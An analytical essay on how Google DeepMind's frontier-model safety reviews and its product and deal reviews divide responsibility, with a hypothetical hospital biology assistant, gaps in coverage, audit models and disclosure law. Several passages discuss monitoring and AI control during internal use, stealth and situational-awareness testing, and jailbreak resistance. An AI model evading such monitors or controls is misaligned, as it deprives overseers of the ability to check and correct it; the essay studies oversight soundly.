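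Someone reviewing a new application can learn from the Gemini 3.7 Flash model card that the model crossed the alert thresholds for weapons and cyber attack, that it shipped with updated safeguards for both, and that Google DeepMind is still working on its resistance to jailbreaks. The card also lists six channels through which Google supplies the model, including the Gemini app and the API for outside developers. However, it doesn't specify which safeguards an application must keep. Google's own reviewers may have fuller documents, but a developer at another company probably has only the card and Google's terms of use. A reviewer could cite the card as a reason to refuse approval, but the card itself can't block an application.

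Model review has more power than application review because models launch first. If the Launch Review forum refuses to release a model, every application that depends on it is normally blocked too. In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that if a model was reaching a critical level without appropriate safeguards, "then we would not be launching". According to King, no model had reached that point as of July 2026.

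An application forum has no comparable power. It can refuse a homework helper, for example, but the model stays available to everyone else. Ordinary harms can still delay a model during its own review. Gemini 3 Pro had to meet "required launch thresholds" for child safety, so failing them should have delayed the model even if it posed no weapons risk.

In practice the model and its applications may launch almost together. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced on 10 November that the newer Gemini 4 model was open to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Consumers normally use a model through an application, so Google had presumably finished any application reviews by then, or relied on earlier ones. If the reviews ran at the same time as the model tests, the application reviewers may have had little time to read the final test results.

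Monitoring after release carries information from products back to decisions about models. Google collects user feedback, examines usage logs and watches social media for signs of trouble. Incidents found this way can lead Google to revisit a model's residual risk or safety case. People on the product side therefore have a way to reopen a decision about a model, though they can't withdraw the model themselves. The monitoring also has a gap in whom it covers. Google describes its misuse detection as covering "our consumer products", but many businesses use Gemini through Google Cloud.

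The last connection is a sentence in the Framework where Google notes that "other risk management and security considerations" may lead to stricter safeguards than the Framework requires. For example, a product reviewer worried about teenagers could ask for tighter filters on a model that had reached no capability level. This is sensible, because a model can be safe by the Framework's standards and still be unsuitable for a 13-year-old. But the sentence only allows stricter safeguards, and Google doesn't say there who can demand them, so it can't be counted as a power to stop a launch.

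### A biology assistant for hospitals

A hypothetical product shows how these connections might work. Google plans to build an assistant on a new frontier model and wants to sell it to a group of hospitals, where it would help laboratory staff plan experiments and operate their equipment.

**The model.** Before anyone outside Google uses the model, evaluators test it for all the Framework's severe risks, and content testers check ordinary matters such as medical advice and child safety. If the results match those of Gemini 3.7 Flash, which triggered an alert for weapons but reached no level, the Launch Review forum can release the model with its usual safeguards. The reviewers may not know about the hospital assistant at this stage.

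The product team then gives the model extra training on laboratory procedures. The product reviewers mainly see this as an improvement, because the assistant makes fewer mistakes. Under the Framework, Google should run its smaller check after this training. Since the model was already close to the critical level, a clear gain in biology would be a strong reason to repeat the full weapons assessment. The Framework doesn't discuss training by customers, so it is less clear what happens if the hospitals train the model themselves on Google Cloud.

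**The filters.** Hospital microbiologists ask about dangerous bacteria every day, and a filter meant for the public will refuse some of their questions. Product reviewers will see needless refusals, which Google measures, and may agree to loosen the filter. The weapons experts would want to know about this, since the filter is one of the safeguards against misuse of a nearly dangerous model. The model has only crossed an alert threshold, so the Framework doesn't require the governance function to accept the risk of this deployment, as it would if the model had reached a capability level.

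Google could also treat the hospitals as trusted users. Axios reported that Google regards wider access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners as "low-risk" restricted releases. The Framework describes such releases as small, private and limited to particular groups. A trial with ten people in one laboratory would fit that description, but a service for every laboratory in forty hospitals would probably be too large.

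**The laboratory software.** Now the team connects the assistant to software that orders materials and controls a robot that measures and mixes liquids. Application reviewers will probably worry that a wrong dilution could ruin a patient's sample. If they follow Chrome's example, they will require a person to confirm each order and each robot run. A weapons expert would worry instead that the robot could do some of the practical laboratory work that amateurs often fail at, even with good instructions.

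The evaluators may have foreseen this, since Google tries to test models with the tools people are likely to attach to them. But its conditions for repeating a full assessment refer to new versions of the model, and connecting it to a robot doesn't create one, so somebody on the product team would have to realise that the connection mattered and call the weapons experts.

**The sale.** If the deal involves custom work, Google Cloud's deal reviewers will look at the hospital group and its plans. They are the first reviewers who can ask whose samples the assistant will handle, where patients' records will go, and whether it works equally well for all groups of patients. If doctors will use its output to make diagnoses, the assistant may also need a medical regulator's approval. The deal reviewers could refuse the sale or set conditions, such as human checks on every result. They would probably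 see little weapons risk in selling to a hospital, and they would usually be right.

Six months after the launch, a technician starts asking how to make a toxin last longer in the air. The hospital controls the accounts, so its managers may be the first to find out. They might treat it as a disciplinary matter, dismiss the technician and never tell Google. If they report it, Google can suspend the account, tighten the filter and pass the conversation to its weapons experts, who can check whether the public Gemini app answers the same questions.

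## Risks that neither review is sure to catch

In the hospital example, Google would learn about the technician's questions only if a manager reported them. The product reviewers and the model testers could both have done their jobs well and still not know. Google's published rules leave at least eight gaps of this kind. Some are shown, meaning that Google's own documents or a public case establish them. Others are likely, meaning that the rules suggest them but Google's practice is not public. The rest are only possible. Even a shown gap does not mean that anybody has been hurt.

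### One hundred invented risks

An invented example helps explain why these gaps matter. Suppose a launch carries 100 risks. Product reviewers alone are responsible for 60, model testers alone for 30, both groups for 5, and nobody for the last 5. Each group catches 90% of the risks it is responsible for, and one group's mistakes are independent of the other's.

The product reviewers miss 6 of their 60 risks, and the testers miss 3 of their 30. Both groups check another 5 risks, and each of these gets through only if both groups fail, which happens one time in a hundred, so they add almost nothing to the total. All 5 unowned risks get through. That makes about 14 misses, over a third of which are unowned risks.

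| Invented arrangement | Risks missed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The starting case | 14.05 |
| Each group catches 95% of its risks instead of 90% | 9.51 |
| Product reviewers also take on the 5 unowned risks | 9.55 |
| Both groups check all 95 owned risks, with separate evidence | 5.95 |
| Both groups check all 95 owned risks, with the same evidence | 14.50 |

Making the product reviewers responsible for the five risks that neither group owns helps almost as much as halving both groups' errors, and it is probably much easier.

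A second check catches far fewer additional risks if it uses the same evidence as the first. If both groups check all 95 owned risks and gather their evidence separately, about one risk escapes both groups. If they read the same test report and draw the same conclusions, they miss the same nine or ten risks, and the second check catches nothing new. Real reviews would usually fall between these two cases. For instance, if half of each group's misses come from errors in a shared report, about five of the 95 risks escape both groups.

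Google's reviewers probably share evidence. A product reviewer approving a homework helper will tend to accept the verdict on the model's weapons knowledge, since they can't repeat the tests behind it. That is reasonable, but the product reviewer's approval then adds no assurance about weapons.

No one knows the real numbers, and real risks vary in severity. Unowned risks are especially hard to count because no one is responsible for listing them.

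### Harms between ordinary and severe

Google has set tracked levels in only two of its four risk areas, though it says it may add more. For the other two, cyber attack and manipulation, the only marker below the critical level is the alert threshold, a warning about severe harm.

Manipulation is one risk that both reviews could miss. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the web version of that model's card, the model was better at changing people's beliefs than a baseline without AI. On the measure with the largest effect, the odds of a change were 3.6 times as high. If 10 people in 100 would have changed their minds anyway, that would raise the number to about 29. The test result was still below the alert threshold. A gang that used such a model to talk pensioners out of their savings could do significant harm without coming near the critical level.

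Google can answer that its usage policies forbid this and that it bans accounts. It also adds safeguards before a model reaches a level, as it did for cyber attack with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The missing levels are documented in Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon, which assessed the model against tracked levels for weapons and loss of control, but not for cyber attack or manipulation. Account monitoring usually catches people after they have started, so some harm of this size probably gets through, though this has not been shown.

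Even the existing tracked levels are hard to apply. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at the AI governance research group GovAI, points out that the tracked and critical weapons levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which Google does not explain. The researcher also finds the stealth level "notably vague" and can't tell which tests would decide it, although it is "arguably the most important" tracked level to get right. Google DeepMind has since given part of an answer by basing its verdict for Gemini 3.7 Flash on tests of stealth and situational awareness, but the card doesn't give a pass mark.

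A severe harm can also fall outside all four areas. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind lists economic, physical, psychological and societal harms, and explains that it concentrated on the areas its experts considered least remote. Suppose hundreds of banks used the same model to assess loans, and in a recession it misjudged all the loans in the same way. The damage could be enormous, but it would not fall under weapons, cyber, manipulation or AI research.

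Google does look for problems it did not anticipate. Its content red team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, trying to provoke failures that standard tests would miss, and Google says it keeps looking for new areas to add. This gap may therefore not exist in practice, because a red team or a product reviewer might well notice such a problem first.

### Tools and data added after the tests

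In the hospital example, Google's rules didn't require another full assessment because adding the robot didn't create a new version of the model. For the same reason, they don't require one when a customer connects any other tool or tunes the model on private documents.

Tools can noticeably improve a model's performance. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, without tools and 51.4% with web search and the ability to run code. But Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer, did considerably worse than the ordinary mode on cyber tasks once Google DeepMind accounted for the cost of the extra computing.

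To test its clients' defences, which is a legitimate business, a security company could tune a Gemini model on ten years of its own reports about break-ins and connect it to a network scanner. If the original model had already crossed the cyber alert threshold, as Gemini 3.7 Flash had, the combination might reach the critical level. Cloud's deal reviewers might ask about it, but only if they treated the sale as a custom project.

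Google's main safeguard is to test models beforehand with the tools they are likely to use. It also has a Novel AI Testing team for new kinds of systems, and a simulated web where agents can fail without causing harm. In February 2026, Google was still developing the ability to test how agents behave over long interactions involving personal data.

This gap is likely because testers can't guess what is in the private files of a company they have never heard of, although they can guess that somebody will connect a network scanner.

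### Later versions that seem no more capable

Google has already used the shortcut for later versions. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the model had no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the Framework's areas compared with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google therefore relied on its tests of 3.7 Flash, which had not reached any tracked or critical level.

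The weak point is that Gemini 3.7 Flash had come close to the critical levels for weapons and cyber attack, crossing the alert threshold for both. Google DeepMind calls the space between an alert threshold and a critical level a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay below the critical level. It could not assume this for 3.8 Flash in those two areas, so the conclusion depended on the finding that 3.8 Flash was no better than 3.7 Flash.

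That finding may well be right. Google DeepMind has also run full assessments when a new version was clearly better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, against 31.1% for its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. The company fully evaluated the new model, and ran extra cyber tests because Gemini 3 Pro had already crossed the cyber threshold. In those tests, the new model was better at cyber tasks but still below the critical level.

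Something similar happened with 3.7 Flash. It scored 47.9% on OSWorld-2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 33.8% for 3.6 Flash, and Google DeepMind tested 3.7 Flash in every area. The expert testing then produced the worrying weapons results described earlier.

A lighter check is most likely to fail when a model improves at something narrow. For example, a new version might get better at working out why a laboratory procedure failed, while its scores on general science questions barely change. If the lighter tests included only general science questions, the developers could honestly report no material change. Evidence shows that Google relies on earlier results for new versions. It may have missed a dangerous improvement by doing so, but this has not been shown.

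### Small and specialised models

Google also uses a large model's results to clear smaller ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* says 3 Flash is unlikely to reach any critical level because it is "less capable than Gemini 3 Pro", which had not reached one. The frontier assessment in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* also starts from the evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A larger model's safety tests can cover a smaller model if the smaller one is weaker at everything dangerous, as it usually will be. But a newer small model can surpass an older large one. Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, was better at situational awareness than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was six months older. Google DeepMind tested Flash separately, so nothing went wrong, but a company that relied on the names "Pro" and "Flash" to tell which model was stronger would have missed this.

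The Framework defines a frontier model by its general abilities, so a specialised model that is excellent at breaking into computers but mediocre at law, history and poetry might not count as one. Google "may" run its smaller capability check on models that are not at the frontier, but doesn't promise to.

Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber is a real example of a specialised model. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* reports that Google restricted it to governments and partners because of potential risks.

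A narrow biology model might be easier to overlook. AlphaGenome reads up to a million letters of DNA at once and predicts how mutations affect the control of genes. It isn't general enough to meet the Framework's definition of a frontier model, so a weapons assessment would presumably be optional. Google built it to study disease, and there is no reason to think it is dangerous. But a later model that designed new DNA could be more dangerous than any chatbot and still fall outside the definition.

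An AI Principles review would still apply, and sensible reviewers would call in the weapons experts, but someone would first have to recognise the problem. The gap is therefore likely for specialised models and possible, though less likely, for ordinary small ones.

### Use inside Google

The approval rule for misuse risks exempts use by Google's employees. Google relies on background checks and access restrictions instead, and says further safeguards "are not required" for now.

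Background checks are a decent but imperfect defense against an employee with a grudge, and they don't stop a criminal who has stolen an employee's password. Access restrictions should help, as should the insider-risk teams that Google suggests as part of security level 2+. Whether these measures are enough depends on how many employees can use a version of the model that has not yet had safety training.

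The stricter rule for AI research and misalignment covers high-risk internal uses, but only of models that have reached a level. Gemini 3.7 Flash had not reached one, so the rule did not apply to it.

Google's engineers already use Gemini for AI research. Google has also used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent powered by Gemini, to speed up the training of the Gemini models it runs on. In tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote a program for fine-tuning a language model, cutting its running time from 300 seconds to 47. The human reference solution took 94 seconds. The model's average score across all the research tasks was still below the alert threshold.

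Timing is also a problem, because a full assessment is due before a new model's first *external* deployment, and employees can start using the model before then. Google may test earlier versions during development, but the rules don't set a date for this. A model could therefore work on Google's own code for weeks before anyone establishes whether it has reached the stealth level. Google's October report has a section on "AI control", which covers monitoring a model and preventing harmful actions. Such monitoring would help during those weeks if it applied from the first day of internal use.

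Google explicitly states the exemption for insider misuse. Employees likely use models before those models are fully assessed. It is possible, but less certain, that this has let a dangerous model do harm.

### Trusted testers and "experimental" launches

Google's exemption for small, private releases has a good safeguard. Before Google skips the full assessment, the governance function has to find the risk acceptable even assuming the model has reached a capability level. This stops people from justifying the exemption by arguing that an untested model is probably harmless.

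But a release to a few people is not always safe. In the restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon that AFP reported, vetted security experts were getting the model without some of the limits that ordinary users would later face. Ten people with an unrestricted model may be a greater danger than a million with a heavily filtered one if one of the ten is careless with a password. There is no public case of a limited release going wrong in this way.

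Google has released AI products to the public while calling them experimental. It did so in 2023 with Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini. On 25 March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental available to anyone for free, without publishing any information about safety tests. In early April its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was "experimental", according to *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development.

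Fortune (2025) described the missing card as an apparent violation of promises Google made to governments, including at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google DeepMind told the magazine that the model had gone through pre-release testing. If so, the review took place and Google was late only in publishing the card.

Google seems to have learned from this. It published a model card and safety results when it released Gemini 3, according to the newsletter thezvi. The current exemption also covers only small, private releases, so a model that anyone can use for free would need a full assessment whatever Google called it.

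### Customers that Google cannot watch

After a launch, Google relies on monitoring to find what the tests missed. Google says its misuse detection covers "our consumer products". Businesses have good reasons to want privacy, and some government customers insist on it. With Nimbus and the classified Pentagon work, Google knew before signing that it would see little or nothing of what the customer did.

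Google also publishes the weights of some smaller models, such as the Gemma family. Anyone can download these and run them on their own computer. If a fraudster does so, Google has no account to suspend and no log to read.

The lack of monitoring affects more than the customer concerned. Google may accept weaker safeguards if its data show few attempts to misuse similar models, but those data leave out misuse that nobody can see. Suppose 50 people try to plan a cyber attack with Gemini, 10 through the consumer app and 40 through business accounts that Google doesn't monitor. Google would count 10 attempts and could reasonably conclude that the problem was small.

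The safeguards here are the contract, the customer's own security staff, and the safety training that stays in the model wherever it runs. Only the training works without the customer's cooperation, and even that fails if someone with the weights retrains them. Google's Argon report has a section on monitoring after launch and enforcement against accounts, so the February consumer wording may understate what Google does for business accounts.

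The gap exists for downloadable models, and the Nimbus assessments show that it exists for at least one large government contract. It probably also exists for ordinary business accounts, but this has not been shown.

### Harms that build up across products

Both reviews assess one case at a time, so a harm that is tiny in each product but large across all of them can pass every review. Product reviewers look at a single launch or deal, and the governance function judges the added risk from "the proposed external deployment".

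Suppose Google adds a shopping agent to Chrome, a thousand online shops use Gemini agents to set their prices, and each application passes its review. One morning a rumour about a shortage of baby formula spreads. The shopping agents rush to buy, the pricing agents raise prices, and within minutes poor parents can't afford the formula, even though no single agent has broken a rule or shown a dangerous ability.

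Google's researchers have published work on this kind of problem. In September 2025 they examined what may happen when AI agents trade with each other at a scale and speed beyond direct human oversight, and suggested, among other things, giving agents identifiers. In December they considered a future in which many limited agents together do what none could do alone, and recommended circuit breakers and oversight of how the agents behave as a group. These are research proposals, and Google doesn't describe them as steps in either review.

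Some people at Google could notice a pattern across products. Central experts review many applications, and monitoring staff compare feedback from different services. The AGI Futures Council discusses long-term effects, but it only gives advice. The Framework mentions "structural risks", but only those that come from AI's ability to do AI research.

This gap probably exists, since no group's published duties include adding up small harms. Large accumulated harm is only a possibility so far, because agents do not yet do most of the buying and selling.

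### The case for separate layers, and the case against

There are reasons to keep the two reviews separate despite these eight gaps. Specialists are hard to replace. Someone who can tell whether a recipe for a nerve agent would work has usually not spent years studying discrimination in lending. Separate groups also give Google several chances to catch an error, as long as they don't all rely on the same test report.

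Many industries divide risk management into three lines of defence. The people who run the business manage its everyday risks, specialists in risk and compliance check them, and internal auditors check the specialists and report to the board. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett described how AI companies could adopt this model. He argued that it could help companies find and close gaps in coverage and help the board oversee management. His argument is conceptual, and he did not measure whether companies with three lines have fewer failures.

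In Schuett's scheme, the engineers who build a model or product are the first line of defence. Google's product reviewers and frontier testers both belong to the same second line, but they look at different things. A risk that neither group covers may not have been checked by anyone after the engineers, and finding it would be the auditors' job.

The closest thing to an audit in version 3.1 is a review, at least once a year, of whether the Framework is still adequate and whether Google has followed it. Google submits the result to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" but doesn't say who carries out the review, so the reviewers may be auditors or the same people who did the original work. The review also covers only the Framework, so a reviewer could find that Google had followed every rule in it without asking what the product reviewers had left out.

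In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues (2020), most of them then at Google, suggested a better way to audit AI systems. They borrowed methods from industries such as aerospace, medical devices and finance, and proposed five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. Auditors would follow a system through its development and keep documents linking the company's principles to its final decision. This would suit the hospital assistant, whose risks changed each time somebody trained it further, loosened a filter or connected a robot.

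Raji and her colleagues demonstrated the method on an imaginary company. The example makes the steps clear, but it can't show that a real audit would find more problems or that managers would listen. Internal auditors can see training data and unreleased models that outsiders can't, but they work for the same company as the people they audit.

The best evidence on whether managers listen comes from interviews. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed about two dozen people whose job was to bring ethics into technology companies' products. These workers struggled to get attention when their colleagues were focused on the next launch. Their results were hard to express in the numbers that companies reward, and raising a problem could put their careers at risk. They also lost knowledge and contacts they depended on because of frequent reorganisations.

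The sample is too small to show how often such difficulties lead to a bad launch, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk. Still, the finding about reorganisations fits Google well, because the 2026 move of its responsibility team was the latest of several. With two separate reviews, staff on each need to know whom to call on the other. Each move breaks some of those connections, and new ones take time to form.

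The experience of banks is a warning about the whole approach. After a series of scandals, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards took evidence from bankers and regulators. Its report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), concluded that three lines of defence had "promoted a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had become blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge colleagues who brought in money.

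The same thing could happen at Google even if nobody is lazy. A product reviewer might read that a model has reached no critical level and assume that someone has dealt with chemistry questions from teenagers, while the weapons tester assumes that the product team will keep its filters for under-18s. Each would be relying on a colleague who is good at a different job. With a single review, one person would at least know they were responsible for both issues.

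Separate specialists seem better than a single group that has to know everything, but only if somebody is responsible for risks that fall between their reviews. That person would mainly need to know what each review had assumed about the other, and to have the authority to delay a launch until someone had checked those assumptions. They would not need to be an expert in weapons or fairness.

### When reviewers disagree

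The GovAI researcher's main complaint about version 3.1 is that Google has not said who has the authority to stop a deployment. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new governance section also doesn't explain who is in charge of each decision, how a dispute moves up the company, or what Google would do if its own teams disagreed.

The researcher behind this complaint likes much of the update, including the tracked levels and the stronger security. Google has partly answered the complaint elsewhere by naming the Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. But that doesn't settle what happens when a frontier tester and a product reviewer disagree, or who can stop an application.

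Outsiders could help to settle such disputes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that early policies of this kind stated an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. In version 3.1, Google still involves outside experts only "as needed". The GovAI researcher objects that Google does not specify when they would take part or what they would be allowed to see. Anthropic, by comparison, has said it will seek outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

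Whether a launch has to wait while a disagreement is unresolved may matter even more than how the disagreement ends. A model has to wait for the governance function if it has reached a tracked or critical level, but not otherwise, and the hardest disagreements will often be about whether it has reached one. If one of the experts who tested Gemini 3.7 Flash had thought it was already at the critical weapons level, version 3.1 would not have specified whether the launch had to wait.

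## What an outsider can check

Anyone can find out, usually within an hour or two, whether Google published evidence of a review, whether it did so on time, and whether the evidence covers the model or product that people are using. Nobody outside Google can see whether a launch had to wait while reviewers disagreed, and good documents don't prove that the review was good. Late publication is one of the few warning signs that outsiders can spot without a leak, though it doesn't prove that there was no review.

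### Six checks

1. Write down when anyone outside Google first got the model or product, and when the public did.
2. Find the model card on Google DeepMind's list and work out when it first appeared.
3. Look for a separate report under the Frontier Safety Framework and read the verdict for each area of risk.
4. Make sure the tests were on the released version, with the same safeguards.
5. For an application, look for safety documents about the product itself.
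6. Note who approved the launch, and what outside testers did and when.

Google DeepMind lists a "published or updated" date for each card, so a later edit can hide a late first publication. A web archive copy from the week of the release is better evidence than today's card because it shows what was public at the time.

Some models have no separate Framework report. At the end of July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page linked to only one such report, for Gemini 3 Pro, although Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Flash models had followed. This fits a policy Google described in April 2025 of publishing fuller safety reports "once per model family" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The model card for a later version should therefore either give new results or name the earlier model whose results Google relied on; if it does neither, the evidence is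 missing.

Even a model card with the right name may describe only one version of a model. When Google released Gemini 4 Carbon to the public in November 2026, vetted defenders kept access to a cybersecurity version with fewer guardrails (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*). Testing how often the public version refuses to plan a break-in reveals little about the defenders' version. Tests of the model's underlying hacking skill are more useful, if Google ran them without the guardrails.

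Applications are harder to check, since their safety documents come in many forms. For example, Personal Intelligence lets the Gemini app and Search draw on a user's own data. Google says users can choose whether to connect each source, chat without personalisation, and have their activity deleted automatically. This is decent evidence of what protections Google built, but it doesn't show that a particular group of reviewers approved the feature. On that point, an outsider has only Google's general statement that its AI launches go through expert reviews.

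The AI Agent Index, an outside catalogue of what companies disclose about their AI agents, can save some searching. Its entry on Gemini records that users can pause or stop the agent at any time. The Index found no tool for monitoring usage, other than a notice when the user reaches a limit.

An outsider can usually learn only in general terms who approved a launch. Google has said that DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. In December 2025, two months before Google's report on the forum, Google DeepMind (2025) also described its Responsibility and Safety Council as reviewing "ethics and safety assessments", so the council was still active then. Neither description is a record of a decision about a particular model.

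The important details about outside testers are their names, what access they had, and whether they had it before the release. After Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, the newsletter thezvi complained that Google had not named its outside testers, since known testers could at least confirm the basic facts of Google's account. In February 2026, about three months after the release, Google named several, including Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode and the UK AI Security Institute, which had received early access.

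### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly fails the check on dates.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google opens the "experimental" version to the public without a model card |
| 9 April | Fortune reports the missing card; Google says it tested the model before release |
| 16 April | Google releases a "preview" version and a six-page card that does not mention outside testing |
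| 28 April | Google adds a mention of "third party external testers" but does not name them |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer report |
| 29 August | British parliamentarians publish their complaint |

Google published the card 22 days after it released the model to the public. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the card "meager" and found its lateness worrying. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a more detailed report would come with the final version of the model.

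The August complaint was an open letter to Hassabis from 60 parliamentarians of several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. PauseAI's British branch organised it. The signatories accused Google of a "failure to honour" the AI safety promises it made at the 2024 Seoul summit. According to Fortune (2025), they wanted Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name the governments and other outsiders who had tested each model.

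A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME, "We're fulfilling our public commitments". The spokesperson said that Google's models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 "is no exception". But Google also told the magazine that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the release on 25 March, so the institute's testing came too late to influence the decision to open the model to the public.

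PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* makes two charges. The first is that Google broke the "spirit" of its pledge to assess risks by publishing the first safety report weeks after release. "Spirit" is the right word, because companies at Seoul promised to assess their models before deployment and to be open about it, but set no deadline for publishing the results. The second charge is stronger, because companies also promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part in the assessments. By PauseAI's account, Google had not stated by June whether any government had tested the model, even though reporters had asked.

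Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a release. If the March version was only an experiment, a model card in April and a full report in June were roughly on time. But PauseAI describes the April preview as essentially the same model, and someone who used the March version for free faced the same risks whatever Google called it. The parliamentarians' definition is therefore better for checking a launch.

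### Gemini 4

Google released its newest Gemini model, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November 2026. It followed Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a cheaper model for everyday tasks, on 12 November. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes the model as offering "frontier-level intelligence" for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost.

Neon passes the same test only if Google published a card for it by 18 November and that card either reports new test results or names an earlier model it relies on. It is unconfirmed whether Neon, Hydrogen and Carbon had cards on the day of their public release, so the newest release can't yet be judged.

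The comparison is clearer for Gemini 4 Argon, which came out five weeks before Neon.

| Check | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| First known outside users | 25 March 2025, the public | 30 September 2026, vetted defenders |
| Public release | 25 March 2025 | 13 October 2026 |
| Model card | 22 days after public release | By the day of public release |
| Fuller safety report | About three months after | The same month |
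| Outside testing | Not mentioned in the first card | Separate sections for weapons, cyber attack and manipulation |

Google also published a post on Argon's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), two hours after it announced the public release. Google's practice has therefore improved a good deal since 2.5 Pro, at least for this model. The report has a section on outside testing for three of the areas it assesses but not for the fourth, loss of control, though outsiders may have contributed to that assessment in other ways.

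The documents may still lag behind restricted releases. Defenders started getting Carbon in the week of 28 October, but it was not among the recent entries on Google DeepMind's list of Gemini model cards when the newest entry was dated 5 November. Governments, however, may now see models earlier. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a business directory entry and so not a strong source, reports that Google took part in the US government's voluntary testing of Carbon before its public release. The British institute got Gemini 2.5 Pro after the public did.

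Carbon also shows why the check on products matters. Google put Carbon into the Gemini app, Search and the programming tool Antigravity on the day of its public release. According to Franzen, Antigravity users could also try groups of agents that split a job and review each other's results. An outsider should look for tests of such groups, because results for a single agent may not apply to them.

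### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made some of these voluntary practices mandatory. It applies most fully to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the day it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarizing its catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A gap like the one in 2025 would now probably be illegal for a model above the computing threshold.

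Calling a model experimental would be a weak defence. SB 53 exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but most people using a free chatbot are not evaluating it. The exemption is more arguable for Argon's first two weeks, when security experts used the model to find flaws in other companies' software. That looks more like use than evaluation, so the September release may have needed its own report. Argon's card is marked "Updated 13 October", which doesn't show whether Google had published an earlier version.

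SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through weapons, a cyberattack or loss of control. An unfair lending tool could cost people more than $1 billion in total and still fall outside the law, because the losses come one applicant at a time. The company must describe its internal governance practices, but it doesn't have to name the person or committee that approved a release.

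New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could ask who approved a model, which the phrase "appropriate governance function" does not specify.

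The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Google signed in 2025. The code's safety and security chapter has the most specific rules on internal responsibility. A signatory must assign four jobs: overseeing severe risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing independent assurance that it is adequate. Examples in the code include a board committee for the first job and the head of internal audit for the last. The company must describe these assignments in the framework it gives to the EU's AI Office, and report to the office on each model. The company only has to publish summaries, and only where they are needed to deal with the risks.

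| Rule | Does it reach product reviews? | Must Google name who decides? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, only catastrophic risks | No, but it must describe its governance |
| New York RAISE Act | Apparently not | Apparently not in public |
| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently not | Apparently not in public, though auditors may find out |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Mostly not, though it covers some wider risks to society | It must allocate responsibility and tell the AI Office |

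The EU chapter covers the same main dangers as Google's Framework, but signatories must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. Those could include a flattering chatbot that persuades huge numbers of people to stop taking their medicine, but most of the AI Principles reviewers' work would still fall outside the chapter. Other parts of the AI Act regulate particular uses, such as scoring loan applicants, but don't require Google to publish its reviews of them.

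### What independent raters found

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. A panel of experts gave Google DeepMind an overall grade of C− (1.76 out of 4) in July 2025 and C (2.08) in December. Governance and accountability is one of the index's six areas, and in July the panel judged it mainly on companies' legal structure and whistleblower policies. A company could do well on both without outsiders knowing who can stop a launch.

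Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), one of the sheets behind the July grades, covers the disputed model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It rates the published detail on the model's biological and chemical tests as moderate, compared with high for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and none for DeepSeek's R1. So Google published its documents late, but they were not especially lacking in detail by the industry's standards.

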